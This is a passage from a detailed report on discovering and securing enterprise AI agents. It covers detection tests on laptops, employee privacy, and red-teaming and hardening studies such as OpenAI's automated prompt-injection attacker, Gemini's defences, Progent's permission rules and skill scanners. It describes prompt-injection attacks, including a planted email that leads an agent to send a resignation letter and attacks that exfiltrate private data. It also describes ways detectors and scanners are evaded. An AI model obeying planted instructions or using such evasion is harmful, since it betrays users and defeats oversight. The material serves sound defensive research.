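Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents* gives Astrix's account of its platform. Astrix connects to agent platforms, looks for agents through the credentials they use, reads data from other companies' endpoint and network sensors, and lets customers add services missing from its catalogue. It then links each agent to its credentials, the resources it can reach and a human owner. The article claims that no agent or service falls outside the inventory, but it reports no test of this. The claim is hard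 to accept because a customer presumably has to know about an in-house service before adding it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, describes Astrix as focused on discovering and scoring existing identities, and finds no single product that covers an agent's whole life, from enrolment to accountability for its behaviour.

Using several sources also produces multiple records of the same agent. The support agent might appear as a repository, a running process and a mailbox token. A team that can't match these records will count one agent as three. Matching on credentials alone isn't enough, because it will merge two agents that share a key.

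*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a simple way to compare a source with the inventory. A scheduled program collects activity records from monitoring services and looks up the system behind each one in the organisation's registry. If the system isn't there, the program creates an entry marked "pending review" and prompts an administrator to register it and assign an owner. The program logs every search, so an auditor can tell one that found nothing from one that never ran. But it can find only agents that send records to a monitoring service, and a person who builds an agent without approval may well not set that up.

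### What an agent leaves on a laptop

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence on a Windows laptop into six layers. Software identity covers names, file locations and digital signatures. Runtime structure covers which program started which, and with what commands. The network layer covers the remote service a program connects to. The remaining layers are installation records, configuration files, and the history Windows keeps of programs it has run. They then sort agents and related software into nine classes and judge which layers give the strongest evidence for each.

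| Class | Example | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Identity, runtime, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Agents and assistants inside other editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
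| Software that runs models locally | Ollama | All six layers |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks and developer kits | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Runtime, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers | Runtime, configuration |

On the test laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python script that behaved similarly left evidence of a command shell (the program that runs typed commands) and a connection to a model. Its software identity was python.exe, which thousands of harmless scripts share. Once such a script has stopped, a search of installed software or Windows history can show that Python ran, but not that an agent did.

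### Behavioural twins

Looking at behaviour can reveal an agent without a product name, but it can also flag ordinary software. Many agents hold a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages, as does much ordinary software on a developer's machine. For example, npm install downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell.

Canale and Soulis describe a program by its behaviour and its identity. Behaviour includes the program's process tree and the number and timing of its connections. Identity includes the name of the software and of the service it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify them the same way, so if only one is an agent, the detector either misses it or raises a false alarm about the other.

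A twin is easy to build by taking a script that repeatedly contacts a model and runs commands, and pointing it at a public index of software packages instead. The script keeps the same process structure but is no longer an agent.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the proof is trivial and that the important question is how often real software is nearly a twin. A model's answer usually arrives in a stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs a command just after the stream ends. A detector that measured this timing might separate many agents from ordinary automation without data on whom they contact. Canale and Soulis tested only simpler rules, so their results are evidence against detection based on process structure and the presence of connections, but not against all behavioural detection.

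Identity has the opposite weakness, because a connection to a model provider shows that a program uses AI, but the program could be a chat window with no tools. Agent Detector therefore looks for a process that contacts a known model service and has started a shell or similar program. It supplements this rule with evidence from the other layers, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services and related sites.

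Agent Detector identifies the service behind a connection by comparing the remote address with the DNS cache, the computer's temporary record of the site names it has looked up and their addresses. Some providers, such as Anthropic, have their own address ranges, which the catalogue can list. Others use a content-delivery network, where unrelated services share addresses. For these, the detector needs the name from the cache and treats a connection alone as weak evidence.

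### The test and its results

The test had 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that weren't agents, and 9 benign workloads. The agents contacted real services with an invalid key, so the services refused the requests and no model processed them. Most kept a connection and a shell open throughout. Some reached a model through an intermediary, used a local server that imitated a model, or controlled a browser. The non-agent components were a program that loaded a model-running library, an MCP server on its own, and a client without tools. Three of the benign workloads were behavioural twins, five were common developer tasks, and one was a loop of harmless commands that had inherited a setting for an AI service.

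Canale and Soulis ran each test on one workstation, five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times as administrator. In each run, a program had eight seconds to settle, and Agent Detector then scanned it three times in 24 seconds. Three simpler detectors sampled the same programs about once a second. One looked for known program names. Another flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendants. The third flagged any program that met those same two conditions, whether or not it was an interpreter. The table gives the majority result over the five ordinary-user runs.

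| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any program with connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. They missed the agent with a local model, which had no outside connection, and the one that controlled a browser and had no shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent whose interpreter had been renamed. The name-based detector found none of the test agents because none was a known product, but it recognised real tools on the workstation. Agent Detector reported all three AI components, while each behavioural rule flagged only the MCP server.

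The perfect score is much weaker evidence than it looks. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for Agent Detector's recall runs from 0.74 to 1.00, and the detectors' intervals overlap. Precision depends on which benign programs are included. Without the three twins, the interpreter rule would have had nine correct alerts and one false one, a precision of 0.90. The majority count also hides failures. In two of the five ordinary-user runs, Agent Detector missed an agent that used OpenAI's service, and in two others it missed an agent that connected only intermittently. When run as administrator, it missed the intermittent agent all five times, which reduced recall to 0.92.

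Canale and Soulis also corrected their detector after seeing its results. An early version flagged the loop with the inherited AI setting. The next version missed every agent whose provider used a shared content-delivery network, because it looked up names in the DNS cache incorrectly. The final version passed these cases, but they were no longer a fair test of how it would handle unfamiliar software, because the detector had been corrected using them.

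Further trials tested known weak points. Agent Detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, with the address written into the script. The behavioural rules caught it but would also have flagged a harmless program with the same structure. All the detectors missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, and another running inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs in a virtual machine on Windows. Agent Detector still found an agent after its interpreter was renamed, because it relied on the connection and the shell.

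To check discovery on real software, Canale and Soulis compared a scan of the workstation with the results of a separate inventory script. All nine expected results matched, including that three tools were active and one was absent. However, the script read the same kinds of records as the detector, so both could miss the same tools. An earlier version of the catalogue had wrongly reported traces of GitHub's command-line agent because Microsoft's code editor had started using the same folder. Discovery software can go out of date, so its catalogue needs regular updates even if nothing changes on the workstation.

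### Why the timing of scans matters

All the main tests started scanning within seconds of the agent's launch, when the provider's name was most likely to be in the DNS cache. To find out how long the name stays there, Canale and Soulis had synthetic agents hold a connection to each of four providers on shared networks. They scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes and repeated the experiment three times. The agents stayed connected, but Agent Detector could no longer link any of them to a provider after 295 seconds. For three providers, the link lasted two to five minutes. For OpenAI, it lasted 55 seconds in one repetition and ten seconds in another, and Agent Detector found no link in the third.

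In normal use, the detector scans two minutes after a user logs on and then every hour. If an agent opens one connection and keeps it for an hour, a scan at a random moment in that hour has about a one-in-twelve chance of identifying the provider when the link lasts five minutes, and one in sixty when it lasts one minute. The provider is easier to identify when an agent keeps opening new connections, because each one can put the name back in the cache. When the test agents closed their connections after each call, 31 scans found an agent connected, and 25 of those could identify the provider.

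Canale and Soulis also tested an intermittent agent, which called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Anthropic has its own address range, so the DNS cache didn't matter. They scanned this agent 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times.

If each scan has a one in three chance of finding the agent and scans are independent, the probability that eight scans find it is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. The measured rate of 15 in 40 gives 98%, and the ends of its confidence interval, 0.23 and 0.54, give 88% and over 99%. On this calculation, hourly scans over a working day would be enough to find most such agents.

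However, scans on a fixed schedule may not be independent. In the main test, both the scans and the agent's calls came at regular intervals. Canale and Soulis found that, in 15 runs, the detector caught the agent if, and only if, the third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start. In the other runs, that scan came up to a second later, after the agent had closed its connection. Repeating the run mostly gave the same result. Similarly, an agent that starts at ten past every hour and finishes within five minutes could indefinitely escape a scan that runs on the hour.

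Randomising the scan times would help with that, but the agent must also be running, as the rate of 15 in 40 applies only while it works. If someone uses it for one hour a day, only one of the eight hourly scans can catch it, so the chance of finding it that day is 38%. The chance is lower when the provider uses a shared network, because the detector must then also find a shell at the same moment. Only 4 of the 40 scans found both. At that rate, even if the scans were independent and the name never left the cache, eight scans would have a 57% chance of finding the agent.

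Scans could run more often without using much processor time. A scan took a median of 154 milliseconds and used 406 milliseconds of processor time, so scanning every five minutes would use about two minutes of processor time a day. That should catch more of the agents that run intermittently, though a script that runs for five seconds would usually still escape. Continuously recording new processes and name lookups could catch the script, but would require storing and sorting far more data. Canale and Soulis recommend such recording as a complement to scanning but did not test it.

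### A model of how unlisted artefacts multiply

The value of finding agents also depends on how fast new ones appear. Canale and Soulis argue that agents could speed up the spread of unapproved software because they write scripts, set up automations and install MCP servers. Some of these artefacts are agents themselves and can create more. In the model, X is the number of unapproved artefacts in a given month and A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent:

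X next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A

Here δ is the share of artefacts that the organisation removes or people abandon each month. Each user creates ρ artefacts a month with an agent. A share φ of existing artefacts can create others, and each artefact that can do so creates σ a month. Artefacts therefore reproduce without a person at a monthly rate of σφ.

If σφ is lower than δ and all N employees have adopted agents, the number of artefacts eventually settles at ρN ÷ (δ − σφ). If σφ is higher than δ, artefacts reproduce faster than they disappear and their number grows exponentially.

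In the illustration, ρ is 0.5 and σφ is 0.10. With δ at 0.05, the number of artefacts eventually grows by 5% a month, doubling about every 14 months. If δ is raised to 0.15, the number levels off at ten artefacts per employee, ten times the level in the version without agents. At 0.20, it levels off at five.

Canale and Soulis chose these values to show the pattern and did not estimate them from data. They know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. The model also leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks, so unlimited growth follows from its assumptions. It does show that an organisation can act on several quantities. Approved alternatives reduce A, tighter permissions reduce ρ and σ, and rules on automation reduce φ. Discovery helps raise δ, since nobody can deliberately remove an artefact they haven't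 found.

Using a single value of δ for all artefacts probably makes discovery look more effective than it is. The artefacts that reproduce include home-made agents, which are among the hardest to find. If a security team removes many forgotten desktop apps but few home-made agents, the average removal rate rises while the number of reproducing artefacts keeps growing.

### Employee privacy and the choice to inform

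A program that finds agents on employees' laptops also monitors the employees. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of documents. It records the presence of an API key but not its value, and it keeps only the site name from a web address. Even so, its hourly records of an active agent together show when an employee works with it. Canale and Soulis therefore treat how long the records are kept and who may search them as part of the design of any deployment.

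The other discovery methods raise similar, sometimes more serious, concerns. TLS inspection decrypts traffic, which may include the text of prompts. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* presents its classifier as a way for an eavesdropper to infer private facts about users, so a technique that helps a security team find an agent could also help an outsider profile its user.

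Canale and Soulis expect most private employers to justify monitoring under European data protection law by their legitimate interest in securing their systems. Consent is a weak basis because employees are rarely free to refuse. Employers must tell staff what data they collect and collect only what is necessary, and Canale and Soulis advise them to assume that a formal impact assessment is needed. In France, employers with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing monitoring.

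When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice with the company's policy and a contact address. The user must acknowledge the notice, and the software records this. Agent Detector never blocks the agent. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know the rules, and that blocking would push some of them towards personal devices, where the employer can see even less. Other software can already block programs and websites.

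Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's deployment guidance for local discovery as saying that "end users are not notified or affected", whereas Astrix offers rules that allow, flag or block an agent's actions before they happen. Blocking is safer than notifying the user when an agent can make payments or send confidential data outside the organization, because the agent would otherwise keep running while the user decides what to do.

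Canale and Soulis did not test whether the notice changes anyone's behaviour. The notice returns after every scan while the agent is present, even if the user has acknowledged it, and people may learn to click it away. They propose a trial of a few weeks on real laptops, with the notices turned off at first, to measure how common shadow agents are and how often the detector is wrong. French law would still require the employer to tell staff about the monitoring before the trial, and people who know about it may change which agents they use.

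## Tests of scanning, red teaming and adaptive hardening

Discovery and scoring don't protect anyone until the security team changes what an agent can do. Some changes stop both known and new attacks, but they also stop useful work. Others barely affect the agent's work, but they work only if someone anticipated the attack. Most published tests cover the second kind, and the people who built the defences ran most of them.

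### Hardening actions, from blunt to fine

| Action | For the support agent | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the agent | Switch it off and revoke its three credentials | Staff take back all of its work |
| Narrow or expire credentials | Limit the database account to the customer whose ticket is open; issue payment keys that last a day | A question about a gift that someone else bought goes unanswered; a missed renewal stops the agent |
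| Limit tools | Keep the four listed tools and refuse "issue refund" | Staff still have to approve every refund |
| Pin versions and require fresh approval on change | Keep the database server at version 2.3; suspend the refund tool if its description changes | A corrected spelling mistake can halt refunds until someone checks it |
| Check each call against a policy | Allow a refund proposal only for this customer's order, up to the price paid | Unusual but proper refunds fail |
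| Retrain the model on new attacks | Wait for the model's provider to do it | The new model may handle ordinary tickets differently |

Retiring the agent makes sense in an emergency or if nobody uses it anymore. Otherwise the retailer should probably start by limiting the agent's credentials, because those limits lie outside the model and hold even if an attacker has taken it over. A credential can't distinguish a refund of the price paid from one ten times as large, so the retailer also needs a policy that checks the inputs of each call. Pinning the database server's version delays security fixes until somebody approves them.

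Ghosh and colleagues advise against defending every interface because this slows the agent down and can give a false sense of security. They recommend placing defences around the components that testing has shown to be weakest, so the value of hardening depends on how good the testing is.

### Scanning an agent's parts

AI-Infra-Guard is an open-source scanner from Zhuque Lab, a security research group at the Chinese internet company Tencent. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that no single method can check a whole agent, because different flaws require different evidence. A known software version is visible from outside, but detecting a poisoned tool description requires understanding its text, and some weaknesses appear only in conversation with the running agent. The scanner therefore has separate modules.

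The infrastructure module sends requests to a network address and compares the replies with 107 rules for recognising AI software. It then checks for known flaws with another 1,443 rules, which cover 75 components. Some findings are close to proof, such as when the module has fetched an exposed configuration file. Others are based on a version number. For 87 of the rules, the module reports a flaw whenever the component is present, and it also reports one when it can't read the version. The retailer should expect more false alarms among these findings. Yang and colleagues state that the rule counts describe the module's scope, not its effectiveness.

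To scan an MCP server, a language model reads the source code or, if only a live server is available, lists the server's tools and calls them with test inputs. The model works from written descriptions of each flaw, and much of each description covers what not to report, because such auditors tend to report too much. The scanner judges a live tool only by its response, since the scanner itself wrote the malicious request. It also has to treat everything it reads as untrusted, because a hostile server could include instructions to report nothing.

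Another module red-teams a deployed agent through conversation, checking whether it leaks secrets, misuses tools, follows planted instructions or accesses other people's data. The module begins with mild requests, escalates after a refusal and stops testing for a type of flaw once it confirms one case. To test whether an agent will fetch a forbidden address, for example, it uses a page containing a known code and counts a success only if the agent returns the code. This approach keeps costs down and makes findings easy to verify, but stopping at the first success shows only that an agent can fail, not how often. A separate module tests the underlying model with about 7,200 harmful prompts from 16 collections.

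The skill scanner compares what a skill claims to do with its instructions, scripts, dependencies and download addresses, without running it, and then rates the skill normal, suspicious or malicious. Its published detection rates come from SkillTrustBench, a benchmark that Tencent Zhuque Lab built with Wu Baoyuan's research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, according to the lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026). They started from 62,652 real skills and produced 5,520 cases, partly by inserting attacks. The scanner's makers therefore helped build the benchmark used to test it. Yang and colleagues also use the scanner's past mistakes to improve its instructions and rules. If those mistakes included cases from the benchmark, the published detection rates are too high.

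The published scores come from 556 of the cases, 390 malicious or suspicious and 166 normal. The table converts the rates that Yang and colleagues report for four underlying models into counts. The last column gives the precision calculated for a collection where 5% of skills are malicious or suspicious, assuming that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

| Underlying model | Risky skills found (of 390) | Normal skills flagged (of 166) | Precision in the test | Precision if 5% are risky |
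|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 389 | 11 | 97% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 376 | 2 | 99% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 375 | 5 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.5 | 386 | 31 | 93% | 22% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest overall score, with a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.997 and a false-positive rate of 6.6%. But precision is high partly because about 70% of the test cases are risky. In a collection of 10,000 skills with 500 risky ones, the scanner using Claude Opus 4.6 would find 499 of the 500 but raise about 630 false alarms. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would raise about 114 false alarms but miss 18 risky skills. A company with few staff to sort alerts may reasonably prefer Gemini 3.5 Flash despite its lower recall.

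Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* lists the same top figures under the name DeepSeek v4 Flash, but Yang and colleagues place that model fifth, so one of the two lists has the wrong label. The scoring also counts "suspicious" and "malicious" as the same answer, so a scanner that rated every malicious skill only suspicious could still achieve perfect recall. If the retailer blocks only skills rated malicious, it can't tell from these scores how many attacks it would stop.

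Other scanners did worse on the benchmark. Tencent Zhuque Lab reports that, with DeepSeek v4 Flash as the model, Cisco's scanner had a false-positive rate of 24% and the lab's own had 3%. It also reports that NVIDIA's SkillSpector raised few false alarms but missed the most cases. A competitor's benchmark is weak grounds for choosing between products, but the results show that changing the scanner can matter as much as changing the model.

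Scanners also differ in which skills they flag as dangerous. The lab cites a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one and 0.69% by all three. This is partly because the scanners check for different things, such as known malware or instructions that could mislead an agent. Using several scanners would therefore widen coverage but also combine their false alarms. Blocking only the skills that all three flag would let through almost every skill that at least one of them flagged.

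An attacker can also design a skill to escape a scanner, and the benchmark's high recall applies only to attacks its builders thought to include. The lab describes June 2026 tests in which the security firm Trail of Bits tried to get past several skill scanners. The test skills exploited files that scanners read only in part or didn't analyse, and language models that accepted a plausible excuse for suspicious behaviour.

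### Red teaming a research agent

Scanning an agent's components separately can't show how an attack travels through the agent as it runs. Ghosh and colleagues studied how attacks travel through AI-Q, NVIDIA's research assistant, which searches uploaded documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. They placed attack text directly between components, for example in the search results, and measured its effect at three later stages.

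This lets testers see which component stopped an attack. In an ordinary test, a malicious document may fail because the search never retrieves it, so the tester learns nothing about the model that would have read it. The success rates from this method therefore apply to attackers who have already got their text in front of the agent. That is a reasonable assumption for the support agent, which reads mail from anyone.

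The team used 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for 2,310 runs. They gave each result a risk score from 0 for failure to 1 for complete success. When the attack came from the user, the mean score rose slightly from 0.42 at the first summary to 0.44 at the final report. When it came from outside documents, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, apparently because the later steps removed material unrelated to the report. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios.

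The retailer may not see a similar fall. AI-Q rewrites its summary several times in a fixed order, and its tools are read-only. The support agent may call a tool immediately after reading a customer's message, with no step in between to remove a planted instruction.

In four scenarios where AI-Q was weak, the team told the model writing the final report not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. The mean risk score fell by about half, but in every scenario some attack still succeeded completely. This is a modest gain against an attacker who can try repeatedly. For example, if a change halves the success rate of each attempt from 20% to 10% and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls only from 89% to 65%.

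A second experiment used 2,200 user requests for harmful material, each disguised as a research question. After the team added written safety rules and a small model that screens text, the share of successful attacks fell from 24.0% to 3.7%. This is a larger improvement, but the experiment did not test whether an outsider can take control of AI-Q.

Language models judged most of these results. In the first experiment, the judge gave the same score as people for 76.8% of 99 sampled outputs, and came within half a point for 98%. In the second, three candidate judges agreed only 66% of the time. The fall from 24.0% to 3.7% is probably too large to be caused by judging errors, though the exact figure of 3.7% is less certain.

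Because the scenarios are fixed, developers can rerun them whenever they change the model, tools or instructions. But a fixed set gradually becomes a test of attacks the developers already know. Ghosh and colleagues warn that static attack collections can't prove that an agent is secure.

### Attack-and-fix loops at OpenAI and Google

AI laboratories can go further by retraining the model itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a loop for hardening Atlas's browser agent, which can click and type on websites for a user. OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections by rewarding it when an attack worked. The attacking model proposes some text, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would reason and respond. The attacking model can then revise the text and test it again before choosing a final version.

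When the loop finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the browser agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model. One such discovery led to a security update in December 2025. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

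OpenAI says that the attacking model found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This supports the case for automated searching, and OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because it can see reasoning that it hides from users. The post shows that the loop found a serious attack and led to a fix, but it is unclear how well the fix works because the post gives no attack success rate before or after the update and no measure of lost usefulness. OpenAI doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection. It advises users to stay logged out of websites where possible, which in effect limits the agent's credentials.

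Google DeepMind published before-and-after figures in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it compares attacks prepared in advance with attacks that adapt to the defence. The researchers created fictional conversations containing private data, such as a passport number. They then planted text in an email or calendar entry to try to make the model send the data to an attacker. Creating a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

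The team first used three automated search methods to attack eight defences that left the model unchanged, including warnings in the prompt and separate classifiers. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, attacks developed against the defended model did as well as or better than attacks developed without the defence. In the other eight they did worse, possibly because the defended model gave the search less useful feedback. A tester who tries only adaptive attacks can therefore also overestimate a defence.

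The team added successful attacks and correct responses to Gemini 2.5's training. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts with attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. The team then let the search methods adapt to Gemini 2.5.

| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
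| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Across the six comparisons, the attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. The new model resisted Beam Search, which builds attacks from strings of random-looking text, but was much weaker against methods that write ordinary language. The most worrying result is that TAP remained almost as effective as before against the calendar tool, which, unlike the email tool, was not in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that a team looking only at the fall from 92% to 18% would have been badly misled.

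The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training, since Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. The researchers think the added capability made the improvement smaller, because models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They used the same three search methods to create training data and to test the result, so the figures don't measure how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

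Combining defences worked better. The team added a one-sentence warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario. Most of the protection seems to have come from the warning. But it can also prevent legitimate sharing. With such a warning, the support agent might refuse to confirm a customer's own delivery address. The researchers also suspect that the warning would work less well against attacks that need several tool calls.

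Companies that use commercial models get the benefits of these loops through new model versions. For the retailer, each new version is also a form of drift, so someone has to check that it still handles refunds properly.

### Permissions that change with the task

Retraining makes a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but even when the model follows them, the program around it can keep the agent safe by blocking the wrong tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with *Progent*, which checks each tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers more information.

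In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email's to-do list asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, a further revision limits messages to that name. If one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it.

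The hidden instruction may also mislead the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore passes each revision to a solver, a program that uses logic to check whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. Progent automatically applies revisions that only remove permissions, while those that add permissions need approval. This prevents the agent from gaining a permission without approval, though the solver can't determine whether the permission is wise. For this to work, a revision that removes one permission and adds another must also count as an addition.

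Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks and attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Results were similar when they connected Progent to four existing agent frameworks and products, with attacks succeeding around 1% of the time.

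In these main tests, the system automatically approved every request for more permissions, to represent a careless user. Attacks still rarely succeeded, mainly because the rule-writing model's requests did not include the permissions an attacker wanted. In a separate comparison, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition. Without human review, automatically refusing all additions was the safest setting, but automatic approval let the agent complete more tasks than fixed rules did.

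Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo were requests for more permissions. At that rate, if the support agent handled 500 tickets a day with four revisions each, staff would receive 120 requests a day and might start approving them without reading them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken approvals weaken the protection, but report that Progent still substantially reduced the success of an attack that exploits them.

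The support agent is a harder case because its work begins with a customer's email. Progent assumes that the initial request comes from a trusted user. If the rules came from the email, an attacker could ask for the permissions he needed, so the retailer would have to write fixed rules in advance. These might let the agent look up only the sender's account and propose refunds only on orders in that account. Progent supports such fixed rules, and task-specific rules can't override them.

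The AgentDojo test also let every task use harmless tools that only read data. That would be unwise here, since the database tool only reads data but can expose every customer's address. On ASB, most remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew the trusted tools eliminated these failures. An accurate inventory would supply that knowledge, so discovery and adaptive permissions support each other.

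Progent doesn't stop planted text from making an agent give false advice, because that requires no forbidden tool call. When Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and its MCP servers, it also doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

### Automated repair and the cost to useful work

Progent makes small changes to permissions automatically. Software could in principle also make larger repairs, such as removing a tool or rewriting a configuration. The closest available evidence comes from operating systems. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026), from the defence contractor L3Harris and Texas A&M University, used language models to fix weaknesses in Linux machines. A scanner had found these weaknesses by checking the machines' settings against published US defence guidelines.

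SHIELDS uses four agents. One sorts the findings, and a fixed filter excludes changes to disk partitions and file systems because they could stop the machine from starting. A second agent proposes a repair, and two more review it, one for quality and one for its effect on the whole system. Both must approve it. SHIELDS then makes the change and scans again for that weakness. If a reviewer objects or the scan fails, SHIELDS can try again, up to three attempts in all.

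The researchers tested six models on machines with about 25, 80 and 250 findings. The best repair rate was 73%, and performance varied widely between models. The largest model did not perform best, and the researchers suspect that skill in using tools to gather information mattered more than size. Most successful repairs happened in the first round.

Agents would probably be harder to repair in this way. An operating system has a detailed public list of correct settings, but there is no comparable list of the permissions a refund agent should have. A successful scan shows only that the setting has changed, not that the machine's software still works. Hamara and colleagues leave for future work both a formal way to undo repairs and reviewers that consider the machine's particular software. Each of their tests started from a clean copy of the machine, so a bad repair had no lasting consequences,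 but at the retailer one could leave customers without answers.

A change that only removes permissions can still do damage. Suppose Progent's rule-writing model gets an order number wrong and limits the agent to the wrong order. The change takes effect at once, but correcting it counts as a request for more permissions and has to wait for approval. An attacker who can't gain permissions might still plant text that causes the model to remove them and stops the support desk from working. This would be less serious than a stolen customer database, and the retailer would notice it sooner.

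There is less evidence on how much usefulness agents lose to defences than on how well the defences stop attacks. The best comes from Progent, for which Shi and colleagues measured task completion with and without attacks and compared several defences. A cruder defence, which chose a set of tools before the task and removed all the others, lost more useful work than Progent and let more attacks through. It could only allow or remove a whole tool, whereas Progent could also restrict how the agent used it.

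Google DeepMind cites Gemini 2.5's high score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbot answers. The score is reassuring about the model's general quality, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent with real tools became more hesitant. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure how their instruction about links affected AI-Q's usefulness. They describe the loss of task completion from the safety rules and screening model as minimal, but don't give a figure.

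The retailer can measure for itself how often a change breaks tickets that used to work, by replaying old tickets in a closed test environment before and after the change. If 200 such tickets all still work, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. For a retailer with 1,000 tickets a week, that would mean up to 15 customers a week with a new problem. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the retailer would need about 300 tickets without a failure, and they would have to include gifts, partial refunds and the other unusual cases that a tighter rule is most likely to break.

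## Measurements of how fast agent tools change

How long a one-off audit stays accurate depends on how often the agent's servers, tools and skills change. Researchers have begun to measure these changes on public MCP servers, and their figures range from 3% in a month to 42% in three days. The figures vary widely partly because researchers count different things as a change, from a reworded listing to a server that no longer responds.

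### Changes in the public registry

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue where anyone can publish a server under a name, and programs look up that name when a user installs the server. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025.

Kraishan, of Texas Tech University, compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version. He checked each server's short description, the software packages to install, and the address of any remote server. Of these servers, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. And 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name.

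The headline figure excludes the other 12,743 servers, which had only one version and so offered nothing to compare. Servers with a recorded change make up 21% of the whole registry. Most silent changes are rewritten descriptions, which Kraishan found in 3,242 servers. Kraishan counts every rewrite as silent, so correcting a spelling mistake counts the same as describing a new purpose.

The 370 moves to another host are more serious. A program that follows the registry would send its requests, and any credentials in them, to the new host. MCP does not notify users of the move. Kraishan believes most were routine migrations, but the registry contains nothing that would let a user tell a migration from a takeover.

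Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. A likely explanation is that developers correct new listings within hours. Kraishan's conclusion that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed goes too far, because the median excludes servers that never changed and many people install a server long after it is first published.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) supports this explanation. Bharti, an independent researcher who runs a scanner for the same registry, reconstructed 120 copies of it from the 89 days up to 28 July 2026. Among new servers with a full ten weeks of records, the rate of change fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A review of a newly published server therefore goes out of date fastest, and a team that adopts a new server should review it again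 within weeks.

### Tools and skills change beneath the listing

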